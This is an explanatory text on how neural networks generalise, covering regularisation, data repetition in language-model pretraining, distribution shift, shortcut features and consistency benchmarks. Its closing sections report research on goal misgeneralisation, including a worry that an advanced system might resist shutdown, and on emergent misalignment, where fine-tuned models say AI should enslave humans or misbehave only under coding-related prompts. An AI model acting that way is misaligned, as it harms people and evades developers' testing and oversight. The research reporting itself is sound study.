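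Dropout is less useful when the network sees each example only once. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on a single pass through the data, with different dropout rates. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Dropout rates had already been falling, from a usual 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the language models BERT and GPT-2, and LLaMA's developers reported no dropout.

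Early stopping keeps the weights from the pass with the lowest validation error. Since validation error fluctuates, practitioners usually wait for several passes without improvement before they stop. The method helps most when labels are noisy, because networks tend to learn patterns before they fit wrong labels. *DivideMix* (2020) reports that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise reached 79.4% test accuracy at its best pass but averaged 57.9% over the last ten. Choosing the best pass by test accuracy inflates the first figure, but with several hundred passes and 10,000 test images, this should account for no more than about two points of the 21-point difference.

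### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different seeds. Suppose the errors that come from the seed have variance $v$ in each network and correlation $c$ between any two of them. For an average of $K$ networks, the variance is

$$c\,v + \frac{(1-c)\,v}{K}$$

With $c = 0.5$, eight networks cut the variance by 44%, and no number of networks can cut it by more than half. Ensembles therefore work best when their members make different mistakes.

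Kim and colleagues trained language models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens. The best single model had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32. Running eight models takes eight times as much compute, but a single model can achieve most of the improvement. They had the ensemble generate text, mixed this with the original tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model had a loss of 3.36.

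### Building in structure, or learning it elsewhere

Weight sharing saves parameters. For example, a convolutional layer can turn a 32 by 32 colour image into 16 feature maps of the same size using patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Each detector then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and one bias.

| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small patches, shared weights | 16 × 28 | 448 |
| Small patches, separate weights at each position | 32 × 32 × 16 × 28 | 458,752 |
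| Every output connected to the whole image | 32 × 32 × 16 × 3,073 | 50,348,032 |

Sharing cuts the number of parameters by a factor of 1,024, one for each position. To measure what this does for accuracy, Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained a deep and a shallow network on CIFAR-10 in all three versions:

| Version | Deep: parameters | Deep: test accuracy | Shallow: parameters | Shallow: test accuracy |
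|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches, shared weights | 1.45 million | 88.8% | 138 million | 84.1% |
| Small patches, separate weights | 3.42 million | 86.1% | 147 million | 81.5% |
| Fully connected | 256 million | 64.8% | 256 million | 72.8% |

Most of the advantage of convolution comes from processing small patches of the input. Sharing the weights adds less than three points of accuracy in either network. The number of parameters doesn't explain the accuracy either, since the shallow network with shared weights has 95 times as many as the deep one and scores only about five points lower.

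Pretraining gives a network useful features before it trains on the new task. Someone with 2,000 labelled photographs can start from the weights of a network already trained on a large collection, then continue training on the 2,000. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, did this for CIFAR-10 with two versions of the same network, one from early in its ImageNet pretraining and one from the end. The version with more pretraining generalised better from the same 2,000 images.

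### When every example is new

Suppose there is so much data that training uses each example only once. At step $t$, the network computes its loss on example $z_t$ before it has learned anything from it. On average over the possible examples,

$$E\,[\,\ell(w_t, z_t) \mid w_t\,] = E_{z \sim D}\,[\,\ell(w_t, z)\,]$$

and the right-hand side is the loss on unseen data. The training curve is then already a test curve, and the gap nearly vanishes. (This fails to the extent that the data contain copies, as web text often does.) Overfitting is no longer the obstacle, so what matters is how fast the network learns.

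Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that learning speed also explains generalisation in ordinary training, where the network sees the same examples many times. They split the test error differently from the usual sum of training error and gap:

$$\text{test error} = \text{test error with fresh data} + \text{cost of repeating data}$$

The first term is for a network trained in the same way and for the same number of steps, but with new examples at every step. Measuring it required far more images than CIFAR-10 has, so the researchers generated six million similar ones with an image model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They trained one network on 50,000 of these images for 100 passes, and an identical network on five million images for one pass.

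The network trained on repeated data had nearly the same test error as the one trained on fresh data, despite its large generalisation gap. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the difference in test error was often within three percentage points. These comparisons measured error as the average probability given to wrong classes, which is smoother than a count of mistakes. The deep convolutional and fully connected networks from Neyshabur's study both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional one generalised much better and also learned much faster on fresh data.

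The comparison has to end when the network trained on repeated data reaches about 1% training error, because after that it hardly changes while the network trained on fresh data keeps improving. More data and augmentation both postpone this point, which suggests that they help mainly by prolonging useful learning.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that repeating training examples hurts performance more with little data or no augmentation, and that the harm can be large in linear regression and near a double-descent peak. Their finding of a small effect also holds only for test error, since test loss differed drastically between the two networks. Language-model researchers usually measure loss, so they can't assume the finding applies to their work. Even where repetition does little harm, that doesn't explain why convolutional networks learn faster from photographs.

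### How many tokens for each parameter?

Large language models brought single-pass training into common use. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) argued for it and described a case where training took 65,000 steps on repeated text to reach a loss that took 20,000 steps on fresh text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the model Chinchilla, worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Their results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use around 2,000.

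Ratios like these depend on a supply of new text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. Developers with enough computation to process more text than they have must repeat it, and the gap can then return.

### What is repeated text worth?

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to nine billion parameters to test the effect of repeating training data. A few repetitions barely raised the loss. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

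They summarised their results in a formula for effective data. If a model makes $r$ passes through $U$ different tokens, the text is worth

$$U\left[1 + 15\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/15}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth $3.7U$ and sixteen are worth $10.5U$, and no number of passes is worth more than $16U$. In this formula, extra passes never do harm. In the experiments they did, and some models' loss began to rise midway through training. The researchers expected that suitable regularisation could prevent this.

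Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with fresh text for each model size. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula would predict this drop after about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong used much smaller models and kept one training recipe throughout, so with better regularisation, repeated tokens might have kept their value for more passes.

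The extra loss from repetition, compared with the same amount of fresh text, followed a simple rule in their main experiments:

$$\text{extra loss} \approx 0.02\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(r-1)\,N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and the loss is in bits per byte of text. For a model with 300 million parameters and four passes, the extra loss is about 0.003 with six billion different tokens and 0.03 with 600 million. The rule also helps to reconcile earlier studies that disagreed about whether larger models suffer more from repetition. They do if the text stays fixed. In that case the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changes.

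Training on one chunk of text several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repetitions over the whole run.

### Limited text and ample computation

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when text is limited but computation is not. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and 200 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes over the text. They then tuned weight decay together with the step size and the number of passes. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, over 30 times the usual value, for the two largest models. With these settings, loss fell steadily as model size increased. Tuning regularisation similarly removes the double descent peak in linear regression.

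| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, limit for ever larger models | 3.43 |
| Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, limit for ever more members | 3.27 |
| Ensembles, limit for ever more and ever larger members | 3.17 |

The last three figures are extrapolations from fitted curves. According to the last one, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to perform as well. An ensemble that the researchers actually trained, with five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Compared with the best single models, the best members for a large ensemble made about twice as many passes over the text with half the weight decay. Each member therefore overfitted more, but averaging removed much of the harm.

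Several groups have since confirmed that strong weight decay helps. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added an overfitting penalty to the usual formula for loss, and found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut the penalty's coefficient by about 70%. D'Angelo and colleagues had concluded that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". The newer results show that much stronger weight decay than usual can prevent a great deal of overfitting when text is scarce, though they don't refute D'Angelo and colleagues' account of the mechanism.

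Weak regularisation can also distort comparisons between methods. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, had seemed to beat ordinary ones when text was limited. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds on 100 million tokens with 257 million parameters. With a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay and other settings tuned for the ordinary model, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. Masking still helped a little, since also training ordinary models on masked copies of the text, a kind of data augmentation, had about the same benefit as using 1.3 times as much text.

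In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) fitted a rule for how weight decay should change with the size of a run. It should rise by about 30% when the number of parameters doubles and by about 60% when the number of passes doubles, and fall by about 45% when the amount of text doubles. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and more computation made it worse. The new settings gave 3.27 for the same computation. Adding ensembles brought the loss below 3.20 at $10^{20}$ operations. Without ensembles, the loss with the new settings eventually rose again, perhaps because the fitted rule did not hold for such large models or so many passes.

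Ensembles are worthwhile only when computation is very plentiful. For 100 million tokens, Baron and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, adding a second model from about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly 7,000 times what the Chinchilla rule would use for the same text. For ten trillion tokens, the factor would still be over 2,000, although this extrapolates far beyond the 400 million tokens in their largest experiments.

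Dropout has not fully substituted for fresh text either. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) reports that a model trained for 256 passes through 134 million tokens still performed substantially worse than one trained on fresh text, even with a suitable dropout rate. The paper predicts a smaller gap under more typical conditions, such as ten passes through a trillion tokens.

### Small fine-tuning sets

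Training on the same data repeatedly is already routine in fine-tuning because the datasets are small. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on question answering, they made several passes over the data and used dropout, even for models pretrained without it.

Kim and colleagues tested their methods on a larger version of this problem, continuing to train a Llama model with three billion parameters on mathematical text. They used four billion of the 73 billion available tokens:

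| Training | Average score on three mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6% |
| The same, with smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with repeated passes | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| All 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2% |

Stronger weight decay did not help here. The researchers describe the result as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the run on all 73 billion tokens used default settings. With four billion tokens, smaller batches alone added almost four points, so a well-tuned run on the full dataset might have beaten the ensemble.

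## Does a good test score hold for inputs unlike the training data?

More data, regularisation and ensembles improve predictions on new examples from the same source as the training data. But people often use networks on inputs from a different source. For example, a hospital may buy a classifier trained on scans from other hospitals. A test score from the old source doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on the new one, however large the test set.

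Suppose two networks, A and B, have to tell cows from camels. In the training source, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand. A uses only the background and labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. B uses only the animal's shape and gets 5% of animals wrong on any background. Both have a true error of 5% on the training source. In a new source where half of each kind stand on grass and half on sand, A's error rises to 50% and B's stays at 5%.

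Theory does limit the change in error. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of the bound, which in terms of error is

$$|L_{D'}(h) - L_D(h)| \leq d(D, D')$$

where $D$ is the old source and $D'$ the new one. One choice for the distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. Here that event is an animal standing on its usual background, which has probability 0.95 in the old source and 0.5 in the new one. The distance is 0.45, so the bound allows an error of up to 50%. Classifier A reaches this limit, while B's error doesn't change at all.

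The bound is often vacuous for real images. If every photograph from a new camera carries a faint trace of that camera, no photograph could have come from both the new camera and the source of the training data. The distance is then 1 and the bound allows any error, even if the trace has no effect on the network's predictions.

### Shortcut features

The background in this example is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but becomes unreliable when the images come from a different source. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) cites earlier work showing that real image classifiers rely on backgrounds. Medical images contain shortcuts too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily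 on surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous. The marks would be missing if the network were used before a doctor examined the patient.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) measures the effect of a shortcut in a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. It compares a linear classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. On test articles from the same collection, DistilBERT had an F1 score (which combines false alarms and missed cases, with 1 being perfect) of 0.9993, and the linear classifier had 0.9905. On articles from another source, DistilBERT's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 61.3%, and the linear classifier's was 94.8%. Guessing gives 50%.

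A badly placed cut-off between "real" and "fake" could explain part of DistilBERT's drop in performance. But average precision, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the articles, also fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and by 5.2 for the linear classifier. Developers could not have detected these drops from validation error, because the validation articles came from the same collection as the training articles. A developer using validation error to choose between the two would have picked the classifier that did much worse on articles from outside that collection.

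### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The ink marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that the photograph doesn't show. A network that uses them therefore has a lower test error, and training will favour it. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with *underspecification*, where a training recipe can produce many classifiers that do equally well on the test set but differ in other ways. Classifiers A and B, for example, have the same test error, so which one the recipe produces depends on its inductive bias and on chance.

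D'Amour and colleagues tested whether networks trained with the same recipe fail in the same way on shifted data, as they should if shortcuts that improve the test score were the whole problem. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested all of them on strongly corrupted versions of the test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in percentage points.

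| Test images | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: deviation | BiT: accuracy | BiT: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 networks' scores differed about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. Their scores on the original images barely predicted which network would do best on the corrupted ones. Pretraining raised accuracy on every kind of shifted image but did not remove the differences between runs.

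The random seed still explains only a small part of the drop in score. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by 56 points, while the differences between seeds are much smaller, and on ObjectNet they are tiny. However, changing only the seed yields few of the classifiers that a training recipe could produce, so the true range of scores may be wider.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random seed. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance in which images were sampled. A clinic with that camera could get a better or worse network depending on the seed, and could not tell which from the ordinary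 test score.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data much better when networks differ widely in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, networks kept almost the same ranking as on the original test sets. Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern under other shifts, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy, after rescaling both with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The points often lay close to a straight line.

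For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy in the worst region. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on images from ImageNet, it explained 99%. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but rarely off it. The line fitted less well for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where it explained 88% of the variation for pretrained networks and 54% for networks trained from scratch.

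A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input be $y\mu$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of many dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\mathrm{acc}_D = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}\right)$$

Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiply the noise by $\gamma$, and move the classes in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to $\theta$, so that movement barely affects the classifier. What remains is

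$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)$$

which is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, classifiers with ordinary accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% have shifted accuracies of about 82%, 88% and 95%. Every classifier loses accuracy, but the better ones stay ahead.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights. A shortcut violates this condition because the change of source alters the feature the classifier relies on. DistilBERT's result on fake news is therefore expected, even though it had the higher accuracy on ordinary test data.

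Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions themselves. Among networks trained to detect tumours in tissue images, those with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten runs did not remove the variation. Another exception was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the pixels, where the line explained only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, the figure rose to 93%, as an extension of their theory predicts.

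A higher test score can even go with lower accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining can change the line that relates a network's accuracy on data like its training data to its accuracy on different data, though sometimes it only moves the network further up the same line. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs they followed a different one. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning lost less accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. This suggests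 that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop.

Increasing size alone seems to help on unfamiliar inputs mainly by raising ordinary accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy as the images changed. But within one family of models, larger models were slightly less accurate on the changed images after the researchers accounted for ordinary accuracy. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* evaluates 194 pretrained models by their performance on the group of images where they did worst, and also concludes that scale is not enough.

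A model's internal representation may contain information that its test score lacks. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) examined 116 pretrained models for images, proteins and other kinds of data, grouped by architecture and pretraining method. In 92% of 454 comparisons between two models from the same group, a statistic computed from the representation identified which model would lose less accuracy when inputs differed from the training data. The researchers chose a separate statistic for each group, so the method may work less well on a new kind of model.

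### Right once or right every time

Researchers can alter test questions to measure how consistently a language model answers, as well as to look for leaks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 easy questions for this, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Those within a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

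Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ are correct, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

with the division applied to each question. One wrong answer out of 24 is enough to reduce it from 1 to 1/3.

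The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the strict score. Four of the 18 models show how the scores diverge:

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
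| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

When questions are repeated, GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always fails the same ones. Its strict score is close to the 90.4% expected if its failures on the four variants were independent ($0.975^4$). A model that fails one variant can therefore usually answer the others, which suggests that it has the skill but that a small change can disrupt it. However, different models often failed the same variant, so some variants were probably harder than the rest of their family.

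About 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This resembles a shortcut, because the familiar wording usually predicts the answer.

These scores don't estimate reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, but nobody tested them on the variants.

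### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

Safety researchers worry about distribution shift partly because a system that takes actions can do worse than make random mistakes. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it still acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which a network controls a character that must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. Training rewarded the network only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

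When the researchers moved the coin, the character still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They then made the wall at the end passable. The character ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so the network had apparently learned to move right rather than to look for the wall or the coin. During training, "move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, a case of underspecification. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

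Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable system can do more harm in pursuit of a wrong goal. They worry, for example, that a highly advanced system might prevent people from shutting it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment to explain how AI systems can come to act against their developers' intentions. The experiment shows the mechanism only in a simple game. "Goal" here describes the network's behaviour and doesn't imply that the network wants anything.

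### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. They asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues point out that companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, so they could cause such changes by accident.

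The 20% figure overstates how common these answers are. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original researchers had picked the eight questions because they gave interesting results, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models, both among the largest, showed it in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found the effect in four large models.

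Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping the fine-tuning early would help, because in the model they examined, the harmful answers and the coding skill did not develop separately enough. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, found that in five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping before it appeared preserved at least 90% of the coding skill. But under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of their early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained version.

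*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of the flawed code and harmless conversations. The model seemed normal on the standard questions, whatever the proportion of flawed code. When its instructions mentioned coding, it gave some harmful answers, and gave them more often when the mix contained more flawed code. A developer who tested the model only on the standard questions would have missed the problem.
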